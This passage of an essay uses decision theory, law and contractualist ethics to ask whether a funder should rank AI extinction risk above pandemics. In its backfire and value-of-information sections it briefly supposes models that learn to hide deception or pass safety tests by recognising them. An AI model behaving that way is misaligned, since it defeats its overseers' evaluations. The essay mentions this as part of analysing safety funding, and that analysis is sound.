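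Its main drawback is that facts about the distant past or other galaxies can affect what she ought to do, even though she can't change them. Tarsney admits that this seems implausible at first. The background also can't include humanity's own future, because both programmes affect that. And someone who cares about the people she can help, rather than the total value of the world, can't appeal to such a background, so both programmes remain permissible for her. For a funder who accepts Tarsney's assumptions and has enough background uncertainty, AI comes first if x is above 12.5, and pandemics come first if it is below.

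## What can be ranked when the probabilities are not known?

Most of the criteria so far need a single probability for each outcome. The running example supplied one, but real evidence does not. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical groups gave probabilities for AI risk as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, and there is no accepted method for a funder to choose between them.

She can work with the whole range instead. The case for programme A can then become stronger if she is unsure how dangerous AI is, but it can fail entirely if she is unsure whether A works.

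### Why one number can claim too much

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the problem using the probability that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone puts it at 0.75, it is hard to see why she shouldn't have chosen 0.75001. Choosing 0.75 also commits her to thinking that this warming is exactly as likely as getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which no evidence about the climate supports.

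Many people also prefer bets whose odds they know to bets whose odds they don't. For example, an urn might hold 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single probability for blue explains both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite.

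A set of probabilities can represent this. The encyclopedia compares the set to a committee whose members each hold precise probabilities that fit the evidence. All the members give red a probability of one third, but their probabilities for blue range from zero to two thirds. A committee on AI might similarly agree about the past but disagree widely about the probability of extinction.

Some people would rather keep a single probability and indicate how easily it could change. One participant in the online discussion *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities* would try this first. A funder who does this can still maximise expected value, but she has to act on a best guess that she may have little reason to trust.

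### Three rules for a set of probabilities

Let P be the set of admissible probability functions, and let Eₚ(f) be the expected utility of option f under a function p in P.

- **Maxmin expected utility:** choose the option f for which the lowest value of Eₚ(f), over all p in P, is highest.
- **Maximality:** f is permitted if there is no option g such that Eₚ(g) > Eₚ(f) for every p in P.
- **E-admissibility:** f is permitted if there is some p in P such that Eₚ(f) ≥ Eₚ(g) for every option g.

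Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the maxmin rule from axioms about preference. Under one axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who finds two options equally good finds a mixture of them at least as good as either. Their rule ranks options by their worst *expected* utility across the probability distributions under consideration, whereas maximin ranks them by their worst outcome. Their rule can therefore distinguish between two programmes that both leave some chance of X.

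Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example in which three decision rules permit different bets. One bet pays 1 if an event happens, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third pays 0.4 either way. The event's probability is known only to lie between 25% and 75%. Maxmin selects the third bet, because each of the others could have an expected value of only 0.25. E-admissibility rules out the third bet and permits the others because, whatever the probability, one of them has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximality permits all three.

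If the set contains only one probability function, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility.

### Doubt about the danger

Suppose the chance b that AI causes X is somewhere between 0.1% and 30%, and programme A removes 2% of that chance, whatever its size. Programme A then lowers b by between 0.002 and 0.6 percentage points. Everything else in the running example stays the same.

The expected loss is 0.98bx + 0.005x + 0.2 with programme A, and bx + 0.0048x + 0.19 with programme B. Both losses are greatest when b is 30%, where they are 0.299x + 0.2 and 0.3048x + 0.19. Under maxmin, programme A is therefore better when 0.0058x > 0.01, or x > 1.7. Since x is 10 even if only present lives count, maxmin ranks AI first for practically everyone.

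This is because the funder faces the unknown danger from AI whichever programme she chooses, and programme A removes part of it while programme B leaves it all in place. People who dislike unknown odds usually choose the familiar bet, and pandemics are the more familiar risk, but she can't avoid the unknown odds by choosing programme B.

Her choice depends entirely on the top of the range:

| Highest admissible chance that AI causes X | Maxmin favours A if x is above |
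|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 1.7 |

Adding one alarmed forecaster to the committee can make programme A look much better, however many calm ones are also added. The same holds for other risks. Programme B removes 4% of the chance that a pandemic causes X, so if that chance might be as high as 15%, B could remove 0.6 percentage points, as much as programme A. Because B also prevents G, maxmin would then favour it at every x.

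Maximality gives no such clear answer. Programme A has the higher expected value when

b > 1% + 50%/x.

When x is 50, programme A is better if b is above 2%, and programme B is better if b is below 2%. The range for b includes values on both sides of 2%, so maximality and E-admissibility both permit either programme.

The funder isn't indifferent between the two programmes, because a small improvement to one wouldn't decide the choice, as it would in a tie. If programme A removed 3% of the danger instead of 2%, both would still be permitted. At an x of 50, A would have to remove more than 40% to be better at every probability in the range.

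The two permissive rules part ways if she can also split her budget. Say that splitting wastes a little money, so that each programme achieves 45% of its full effect. The table gives the expected loss that each option removes at an x of 50, in hundredths of the badness of G:

| Option | b = 0.1% | b = 2% | b = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 0.1 | 2 | 30 |
| Programme B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Split budget | 0.9 | 1.8 | 14.4 |

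The split is not the best option at any probability, so E-admissibility rules it out. Maximality permits the split because it beats A at the bottom of the range and B at the top. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) lists permitting such options as the first fault of maximality, though he still finds the rule plausible enough to take seriously. For a funder it may not be a fault, since splitting the money protects her from a bad mistake in either direction.

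### Doubt about the remedy

The uncertainty could instead be about the effect of programme A, with the chance that AI causes X fixed at 5%. The programme might cut that chance by up to 0.25 percentage points or raise it by up to 0.05. The midpoint of this range is a cut of 0.1 points, as in the original example.

At worst, programme A leaves a 5.55% chance of X from all causes, while programme B leaves 5.48%. Programme B also leaves a lower chance of G, so maxmin ranks B above A at every x. Maxmin also ranks A below doing nothing, which leaves a 5.5% chance of X.

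Maximality is again more permissive. If programme A achieves the full 0.25 points, it is better than B when x is above about 4.3, so above that ratio the funder may choose either programme.

If she is unsure about both the size of the danger and the effect of the remedy, programme B ranks higher under maxmin. Suppose again that b is between 0.1% and 30%, and that the effect of programme A could be anything from raising b by 1% of its value to lowering it by 5% of its value. In the worst case for A, b is 30% and the programme raises it to 30.3%.

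An advocate who stresses how little anyone knows about AI should therefore specify whether he means the size of the danger or what would reduce it. Ignorance about the size supports programme A under maxmin, but it often comes with ignorance about what would reduce the danger, which counts against A. To satisfy a maxmin funder, he would have to show that even the lowest admissible estimate of A's effect is larger than the 0.02-point cut B achieves. If that estimate were 0.05 points, the funder would choose A when x was above about 33.

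### How could AI safety work backfire?

The rise in risk considered in the example could also happen in practice. A common argument is that safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots, and investment rose. Paul Christiano, one of the method's developers, has defended the work, partly on the grounds that companies had other ways to build similar products.

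A second argument is that concern about the dangers of AI can increase competition to build it. Founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited those dangers among their reasons for starting the companies, which now compete to build the most capable systems. Public warnings can also lead governments to compete if they conclude that they must get such a powerful technology first.

Safety work may also reassure people too much. A test that misses a dangerous ability could lead a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Training a model not to show signs of deception might teach it to hide deception.

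These arguments do not show that AI safety work does more harm than good. Publishing a technique does little harm if another company would soon have found it. The arguments also apply to some programmes much more than others. They apply more to research that makes models more capable than to a rule that companies must report accidents, so the funder should set a separate range for each programme. She should do the same for pandemics, where work on dangerous pathogens can cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

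A maxmin funder can also be too cautious if she judges each programme alone. Suppose one AI programme cuts the chance of X by 0.15 points if advanced AI arrives soon but raises it by 0.10 points if it arrives late, and another does the reverse. If she has no idea when advanced AI will arrive, maxmin ranks each programme below doing nothing, so she rejects both, even though together they would cut the chance by 0.05 points in either case.

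The example adapts a pair of bets that the philosopher Adam Elga used in 2010 to argue that probabilities should be precise. He claimed that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers found a rule that forbids this, and Elga accepted the correction. Some philosophers reply instead that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both. The funder can avoid the problem in practice by assessing the two programmes as one package.

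### Does a reasonable priority have to hold on every probability?

Gilboa and colleagues connect these rules to their two senses of rationality. Under their axioms, a choice is objectively rational (it can be proved right to others) only if its expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under *every* probability function in the set. A choice is subjectively rational (it cannot be proved wrong) if it satisfies maxmin.

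Gilboa and colleagues link the two with a condition they call Caution. The decision-maker ranks a certain option at least as high as an uncertain one unless there is proof that the uncertain one is at least as good. When only programme A's effect is in doubt, programme B counts as the certain option, because its expected value is the same under every admissible probability. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that many people find such caution extreme, and mention models that use a narrower set of probabilities for the final choice.

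"Reasonable" could then mean that AI comes first on every admissible probability. This is a demanding but clear standard. If programme A certainly removes 2% of the danger, it passes when the *lowest* admissible value of b is above the following limit:

| Severity ratio (x) | Lowest admissible chance that AI causes X must be above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6% |
| 12.5 | 5% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1.05% |
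| Extremely large | 1% |

AI can take priority under every probability in the set at a severity ratio (x) of 50 if the set contains only figures above 2%, but not at any ratio if it includes the sceptical forecasters' 0.12%. The dispute then becomes which probabilities to include.

A weaker standard would require AI to come first on most admissible probabilities, but whether it does depends on the scale used to measure them, and the evidence does not determine which scale is right. When x is 50, programme A is better if b is between 2% and 30%. That interval covers 94% of the range from 0.1% to 30% in percentage points, but 47% on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%.

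A debate about the essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* concerns the same point. One critic argues that each probability function in the set is only one way to represent the available information, so the number of functions that favour an option doesn't show that it is better. On this view, if the functions disagree about which of two options is better, the information favours neither.

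The essayist replies that the border between plausible and implausible probabilities is vague, and that a small change in where someone draws it can take maximality from no ranking to a full preference. In the running example, with an x of 50, maximality permits both programmes if the lower limit is 1.9% but requires A if it is 2.1%. The essayist would prefer a rule whose rankings change gradually, such as one that compares the midpoints of the options' ranges of expected value.

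Ranking options by the midpoints of their ranges also has a fault, which one of the judges of the essay competition pointed out: adding the same background event to two options can reverse their order. Suppose that one option is worth 1, −1, −1 and −1 under four probability functions, and another is worth 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 and −1, so the first option ranks higher. Now add a background event worth −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both. The midpoints become −1 and 0, and the second option ranks higher, although the difference between the options hasn't changed under any of the four functions. A funder who used this rule might switch from AI to pandemics because of uncertainty about an asteroid that neither programme affects. The essayist accepts that this can happen and considers it less serious than maximality's sudden jumps.

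Someone still has to decide which probabilities to admit. Gilboa and colleagues say that what counts as hard evidence is "ultimately a subjective matter", and compare it to choosing a significance level in statistics. A funder could admit every estimate from a published survey, or only those from forecasters with a good record on similar questions. Advocates of AI safety would be tempted to exclude sceptics as uninformed, and sceptics would be tempted to exclude people who are worried as self-selected. The funder can at least choose her rule before she knows which programme it favours, and apply the same rule to pandemics. This makes her range of probabilities harder to manipulate, but doesn't make it correct.

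### Cluelessness about the distant future

So far the doubt has been about effects the funder can name. Some philosophers think the effects she can't foresee at all are the larger problem.

Mogensen describes how Johann Kühberger reportedly rescued a boy from drowning in the Danube and later said the boy was Adolf Hitler. The rescue did immediate good but eventually had terrible results. Every act has consequences that spread through history in this way, and if they matter morally, they may outweigh the ones we can see. The philosopher James Lenman concluded in 2000 that we are clueless about which acts have the best consequences.

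Calculating expected value requires only the probabilities of the possible consequences, not knowledge of which will occur. Hilary Greaves thinks that this works when unseen effects are equally likely to go either way, but not when there are real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. In her example, distributing mosquito nets against malaria saves children's lives, which may raise or lower the future population, and a larger population may be good or bad.

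Mogensen uses a set of probabilities and maximality to compare two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a seriously ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under some admissible probabilities, however, granting the wish has better expected long-run effects, so a donor who cares impartially about all consequences need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. He concludes that we lack a compelling decision theory that accounts for the long run and our ignorance and still supports the usual rankings of causes.

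The same reasoning applies to programmes A and B when x is very large. Programme A lowers the chance of X by 0.08 percentage points more than B does, an advantage worth 0.08% of the future's value. But A might also change which companies lead in AI, how governments cooperate, or who holds power a century from now. If some admissible probability puts the expected loss from these side effects at 0.1% of the future's value, A is no longer better than B on every admissible probability, even when everyone agrees how much A reduces extinction risk.

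Mogensen may even have understated the problem. Jim Buhler argues in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal* that Mogensen leaves out crucial considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Not having thought of a possibility is called unawareness. It is a more basic problem than not knowing an outcome's probability, because people can't assign any probability to an outcome that hasn't occurred to them.

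One response to unawareness is to build capacity, for example by training people and saving money so that later generations can deal with problems as they discover them. In the debate about *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a critic objects that any concrete way of building capacity also has large side effects. It might influence who gains lasting control of the future, and nobody can tell in which direction. The essayist agrees that such effects are probably large, but denies that they make all comparisons impossible. The essayist thinks unawareness makes it more valuable to be able to act on new considerations, and sees no equally strong argument that capacity does harm.

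Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as less radical. He thinks our estimates of long-run effects are fragile, meaning that further evidence could easily change them, but that we can still act on the best ones we have. Greaves grants that a response like this may be right, though she suspects the problem goes deeper.

Cluelessness is less of a problem for a funder who gives little weight to the distant future. If she counts only people alive today, the unforeseeable effects that matter to her play out over decades rather than millions of years. The problem is most serious for advocates who rely on a very large x, because their case for putting extinction first depends on the long run, which they know least about.

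### When should research come before mitigation?

If the probabilities are in such doubt, the funder might do better to spend money on finding out more. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, offers a way to calculate how much that is worth. ("GCR" stands for global catastrophic risk.) Research is worth its price as long as research and mitigation together reduce more risk per dollar than mitigation alone. In slightly simplified notation, the most that she should pay is the expected value of

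c₀ × (R₁ / R₀) − c₁,

where c₀ and R₀ are the cost and risk reduction of the programme she would choose without research, and c₁ and R₁ are those of the programme she would choose after it.

Barrett's illustration compares a $7.5 billion system for tracking and deflecting asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile of food for all of humanity. On average, the stockpile removes more risk per dollar because it would also help after a nuclear war. But his figures for nuclear war are so uncertain that there is a 20% chance the asteroid system is the better buy. Perfect information would be worth about $2 billion. If he leaves nuclear war out, the asteroid system is almost certainly better, and the value of perfect information falls to $400 million.

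His formula counts all catastrophes as equally bad, so we can apply it to the running example by counting only X. Suppose first that each programme costs $100 million, that the chance that AI causes X is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, and that programme A removes 2% of that chance. Without research, the funder chooses A and removes 0.1 percentage points on average. With perfect information, she chooses A if the chance is high (removing 0.198 points) and B if it is low (removing 0.02 points), for an average of 0.109 points. This average is 9% higher, so the information is worth at most $9 million.

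Now suppose that she knows the danger but not whether programme A would reduce it. The programme is equally likely to cut the chance of X by 0.25 points or to raise it by 0.05. Perfect information would let her avoid the harmful case, raising the average reduction from 0.1 to 0.135 points. She should pay up to $35 million for that information.

Real research is never perfect. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth much less:

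| What the funder doesn't know | Value of a perfect study | Value of a study that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| How likely AI is to cause X | $9 million | Nothing |
| Whether programme A helps or harms | $35 million | $5 million |

The 80% study of the danger has no value to her because it can't change her decision. Even if it found a low danger, programme A would still remove 0.041 points on average, about twice as much as programme B. A study of whether A backfires could change her decision. On these figures, a $4 million trial of whether a safety method works is a reasonable purchase, while another survey of the probability of extinction is a poor one. If the two programmes' average reductions were closer, that order could reverse, because a weaker study of the danger might then change her choice.

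Barrett's method needs a probability for each possible answer, but a funder may have only a range, and more evidence may not narrow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a friend takes a claim you know nothing about and writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You can't see which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 50%. If the coin lands with the claim facing up, it has landed heads only if the claim is true, so your range for heads widens to everything from 0% to 100%. A safety test could similarly widen the funder's range if she has no idea whether a model passes because it is safe or because it has recognised the test.

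Too wide a range can also prevent her from learning. If she starts with every probability from 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence will rule any of them out. But if she starts with a range of 0.1% to 30%, evidence that is ten times as likely if AI won't cause X as if it will would lower the range to between 0.01% and about 4%. If only present lives count, programme B would then be better at every probability in her range.

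## Can the priority be justified to the people who bear the risks?

So far, the funder's choice has only had to fit her own aims and attitude to risk. But "reasonable" can also mean justifiable to the people who would die if she chose badly. Courts, regulators and moral philosophers have each developed a test for this.

### Reasonable care in law

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge was partly at fault for leaving it unattended in New York harbour, where it broke loose and sank. Under the formula he proposed, someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

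B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Since few precautions remove a danger completely, P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. If a night watchman costs $50 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 loss by one in a thousand, the owner saves $100 in expected losses and ought to hire him.

The Hand formula is thus an expected-value rule with a legal duty attached. It can be used to test whether a precaution is worth its cost, but not to decide which of two worthwhile precautions comes first. If programmes A and B cost $100 million each and only present lives count, A prevents an expected death for about $13 and B for about $10, so both pass easily. A funder who can afford only one has to compare their net benefits, and the break-even ratio of 12.5 applies again.

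British law is stricter. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and in a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that this duty ends only where the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. A watchman who cost $250 would fail Hand's test, but a British employer might still have to hire him, because a cost of two and a half times the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate. The employer must also prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

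If k is the highest acceptable ratio of cost to benefit, the British test requires a precaution when B < k × P × L. Using the same k for both programmes raises both values by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. But British regulators generally expect k to be higher where the danger is greater. In the running example, each person has a 5% chance of dying from AI and a 2.5% chance of dying from a pandemic (a tenth of 20%, plus 0.5%). If k were proportional to these figures, programme A's benefits would count double, and the break-even ratio would fall from 12.5 to about 5.6. AI would then come first even if only present lives counted.

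This is a weak reason to choose A. A larger k for greater dangers makes sense when some workers face more danger than others, since it directs protection to those who need it most. Here the same people face both dangers, and reducing either by a percentage point makes them safer by the same amount. As with other rules that use baseline probabilities, dividing AI risk into several smaller risks would also remove its advantage.

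Both legal tests apply mainly to people whose own activities create a danger, so they apply more directly to an AI developer than to a donor. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion on further testing and lower the chance of X by one in 100,000. That would prevent 80,000 expected deaths, worth $800 billion at $10 million each, so a developer that refused would fail Hand's test. But negligence law usually makes careless people pay after the harm is done, and after X nobody would be left to sue, so the duty would have to come from rules that apply beforehand.

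### How much extinction risk may anyone impose?

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) asked how strict such rules should be. Some people feared that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the chance of this was below one in 50 million over the collider's ten-year life, and called this a safe and stringent limit.

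Kent multiplied that upper limit by the world's population, then six billion, and got 120 expected deaths, though the true risk may have been zero. He thought the authorities would never have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people, so the authorities should not have accepted the limit as reassuring enough. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

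To find an acceptable limit, Kent started from British rules on nuclear waste:

1. The rules required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it fell below one in a million a year for the people most exposed.
2. A typical accident of this kind might kill about five people, which gives five millionths of an expected death per year.
3. Dividing by six billion gives a chance of killing everyone of roughly one in 10¹⁵ a year.
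4. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at about its present size, extinction would also prevent some 10¹⁷ future lives. Counting them lowers the limit to about one in 10²².

The third step depends on adding up deaths across people. For any one person, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction is no more dangerous than living beside the waste site. Someone who cares only about the risk to each individual could therefore accept a limit a billion times higher than Kent's.

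Kent admits that his limits on acceptable risk leave out the benefits of an activity, and that a full cost-benefit analysis might justify a higher risk. In that case, the analysis would show that the risk was worth taking, but not that it was negligible. Leaving out benefits matters more for AI, whose developers promise large ones, than for Kent's original argument about the collider, because he thinks the public would have rejected 120 certain deaths even after considering the collider's benefits.

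Kent rejects the "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial extinction risk if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Many thoughtful people find the test sensible, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens can't excuse its risks by saying that AI is more dangerous.

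Kent's limits don't justify putting AI first, because the 5% and 0.5% chances in the running example both far exceed them, whichever programme the funder chooses. The limits are more useful for judging people who want to create a new risk than for dividing money among existing risks.

### Catastrophic risk in American regulation

American agencies use cost-benefit analysis for major regulations. In *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (2022), Phillips-Robins proposed adding catastrophic and existential risks to Circular A-4, the White House's guide to this analysis. Agencies would quantify costs and benefits, and would also give a convincing verbal argument whenever the result depended on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He also proposed an executive order requiring agencies to report each year on the extreme risks relevant to their work.

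Phillips-Robins rejects precautionary rules and denies that uncertainty can ever be too deep for us to assign probabilities. People who say they can't estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway still take the train, so he infers that they consider the chance negligible. But taking the train shows only that they put the chance below some level, not that they have a single number in mind.

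His demand for an argument in words has a better basis. A claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to rest on a calculation error than a claim that it will save ten. An agency should therefore give a speculative estimate less weight and rely more on what it knows about similar policies. For programme A, officials would want to know how the research would prevent a disaster, not only that someone had estimated a reduction of 0.1 percentage points.

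The Office of Management and Budget published a revised version of the circular in November 2023 but has since withdrawn it and reinstated the 2003 text. *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* dates the withdrawal to February 2025, while Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft, dates it to January. Any guidance on catastrophic risk that was new in the 2023 version no longer applies.

An executive order of 1993, still in force, requires agencies to analyse costs and benefits and to consider effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider" (McCabe, 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). An agency can therefore still make the kind of case that Phillips-Robins wanted, but its officials have much freedom to decide what to count. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would stop putting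 a money value on the health benefits of reducing two common air pollutants. The agency argued that such values suggested more certainty than the evidence supported, and said it was considering other methods (Mondaq, 2026, *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math*).

Researchers have far better evidence about air pollution than about extinction. If officials can leave out the value of cleaner air because it is uncertain, they can more easily leave out the value of AI safety. A cost-benefit rule does little to protect people at risk unless it also specifies how to treat benefits that nobody can measure well.

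### What each person could object to

Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses across people. Contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory, is instead based on the objections each person could raise. An act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A person's objection has to be about how the principle would affect her, and several people can't combine small objections into one large one.

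In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during the World Cup final. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for ten minutes. However many millions are watching, no viewer's objection to the interruption is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to being left in pain, so the person who can help must rescue him.

Scanlon compares what finally happens to people. Many contractualists prefer an *ex ante* version, which compares each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In this version, the strength of a person's claim to help depends on how much the help improves their expected welfare. This explains why a mass vaccination programme can be justifiable even though the vaccine will almost certainly harm a few people, because each person had reason to want it beforehand.

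In the running example, programme A lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.10 percentage points. If G is equally likely to kill anyone, programme B lowers it by 0.12 points, 0.10 by preventing G and 0.02 by preventing X. Everyone alive has a stronger claim to B, so the *ex ante* test favours pandemics. Small changes to the figures can reverse this:

| Change | A lowers each person's risk by | B lowers each person's risk by | Favoured |
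|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 pp | 0.12 pp | B |
| A cuts the chance of X by 0.15 pp | 0.15 pp | 0.12 pp | A |
| B cuts the chance of G by only 0.7 pp | 0.10 pp | 0.09 pp | A |
| The pandemic kills a twentieth of people, not a tenth | 0.10 pp | 0.07 pp | A |
| AI is twice as dangerous, but A's cut is the same | 0.10 pp | 0.12 pp | B |

The result would also change if dying in X were more than 25% worse for a person than dying in G. Dying in X might be that much worse, because X would also kill her children and destroy everything she hoped would outlast her. But the survivors of G would lose relatives and perhaps their livelihoods, which strengthens their claims to B.

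The size of the future reverses the result under expected value, but it can't do so under contractualism. A Rethink Priorities essay on contractualism and the choice of causes argues that any particular possible person is extremely unlikely ever to exist, so preventing extinction barely improves her prospects. Contractualism doesn't allow trillions of such tiny claims to be added together. To meet this test, an advocate of AI safety has to show what his programme does for people already alive.

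The test gives the same answer as counting expected deaths among the living when everyone faces the same risks, but the two can give different answers when the risks are unequal. Suppose that G would kill the same tenth of humanity whenever it happened, perhaps people with no access to vaccines. Programme B then lowers their risk by 1.02 points and everyone else's by 0.02. If the funder chooses A, each vulnerable person loses 0.92 points of protection that B would have given her, whereas if the funder chooses B, each of the others loses only 0.08 points. The others would have the stronger claim only if A cut the chance of X by more than 0.52 points.

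At a cut of 0.50 points, programme A would prevent 40 million expected deaths and B 9.6 million, yet a strict contractualist would choose B. Most people would find that hard to accept. A more moderate contractualist gives weight to large numbers when the claims on both sides are nearly equal, as they are here (0.48 against 0.52), and would probably choose A.

### Malaria nets and extinction

Rethink Priorities uses the *ex ante* test to argue that donors should generally choose malaria nets over work on existential risk. The argument has three steps:

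1. Preventing a grave harm to a few people takes priority over preventing tiny harms to any number of others, as in the case of Jones.
2. The same holds for chances of harm. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 others have a 1% chance each. Someone who can protect either Amy or the others should probably protect Amy, although protecting the others would save two people on average and protecting her only half a person.
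3. Nets lower some people's risk of death by much more than work on existential risk lowers anyone's.

The last step is an empirical claim, and Rethink Priorities concedes that it could be false for AI. If the danger to people now alive is high enough, and a donor can reduce it enough, work on AI "clearly beats" work on global poverty even under contractualism. Rethink Priorities doubts that most people should believe both conditions are met, because estimates of the danger vary widely and a typical project might remove only a ten-thousandth of it.

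Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose that delivering a net costs $5, that each net protects one child, and that $4,500 spent on nets saves one life, the GiveWell figure that Mogensen used. Each net then lowers a child's risk of death by one in 900, or 0.11 percentage points. If programme A removes 2% of the danger from AI, as it does in the running example, its benefit to each person compares with a net as follows:

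| Chance that AI causes X | A lowers each person's risk by | Compared with a net |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (sceptical forecasters) | 0.0024 pp | About 1/46 as much |
| 5% (running example) | 0.10 pp | Nearly as much |
| 20% (worried forecasters) | 0.40 pp | 3.6 times as much |

Each person's claim to programme A is stronger than a child's claim to a net if we use the worried group's figure, but much weaker if we use the sceptical group's. The figures for A are somewhat too high, because both groups were forecasting to 2100 and many people now alive will have died of something else by then.

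The fixed 2% may be far too optimistic. In the three cases described from Duffy's report, a successful project removes at most a hundredth of a percentage point of extinction risk. If $100 million achieved that, a net would do eleven times as much for the child who received it as the reduction in risk would. That gap is much smaller than the fiftyfold difference between Amy and the others, and contractualists have not agreed on a ratio at which a claim becomes too small to count.

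AI might also lead to outcomes worse than death. Rethink Priorities accepts that a tiny reduction in one person's chance of decades of torture could outweigh a much larger reduction in another person's chance of dying. But it considers such outcomes very improbable, and thinks a donor who appealed to them would struggle to justify himself to a child with malaria.

### Whose values decide which risks count?

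The tests above ask the funder to imagine what other people could accept. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at two of the leading research centres on existential risk, argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that those people should have an actual say. They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three ideas: that humans should develop into something better, that a larger total of happiness is always better, and that the distant future matters most. They think few people hold all three. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the second idea.

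These values affect which events count as catastrophes. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity. A billion years of peaceful, equal and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp also question Ord's proposal that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. People already need some idea of that potential to know what threatens it.

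They believe the same values influence the choice of programmes. Ord considers AI the greatest risk, but they point out that his recommendations support research on safe AI rather than delaying or halting development. Someone who doesn't regard advanced AI as part of a good future might prefer a moratorium. The funder in the running example also chooses between two programmes that somebody has already selected, and neither is a moratorium.

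Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be true. They also accept that most people would agree extinction should be avoided, so their objection is weaker against a criterion that counts only deaths among people now alive. Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending, for example, doesn't depend on transhumanism or a vast future. The objection is strongest against a severity ratio that depends on the value of future generations.

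Cremer and Kemp would reply that values also affect the probabilities. Researchers have to imagine how AI could kill everyone, and which scenarios they find plausible may depend on their interests and background. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the less worried superforecasters also ranked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. This partly answers the objection, though they may have read the same arguments.

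Funding can also discourage disagreement. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer describes losing friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, partly in disputes about whether it would cost the authors and their institutions funding. This is one side's account, and it doesn't show that the paper's criticisms are correct. But if researchers fear losing their grants, a funder should be careful about treating their agreement as independent evidence.

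### Can a fair procedure replace a criterion?

Cremer and Kemp want groups of ordinary citizens to discuss policies on catastrophic risk before governments adopt them. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements, and that people who would bear the risks are unlikely to approve extreme measures. They cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which have recommended far-reaching action.

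Phillips-Robins notes that voters seldom reward politicians for spending money now to prevent a disaster in fifty years. In Elga and colleagues' experiments, members of the public spread money too evenly among existential risks, even when they knew the probabilities. The participants worked alone, so discussion with experts might have helped them. But an assembly can't learn from its mistakes about extinction, and the people with the most at stake may be foreigners or not yet born.

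Even a well-informed assembly needs some way to get from its members' opinions to a decision. Suppose three members agree to maximise expected value but disagree about the inputs:

| Member | Is x above 12.5? | Does A cut the chance of X by 0.1 pp? | Preferred programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | A |
| Second | Yes | No, by much less | B |
| Third | No | Yes | B |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | B |

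The members choose programme A if they vote on the inputs and apply the criterion to the results, but B if they vote directly on the programmes. Both methods give each member an equal vote, so fairness alone doesn't settle which programme should win. After a vote on the inputs, the losing side can at least see why it lost and what evidence would change the decision.

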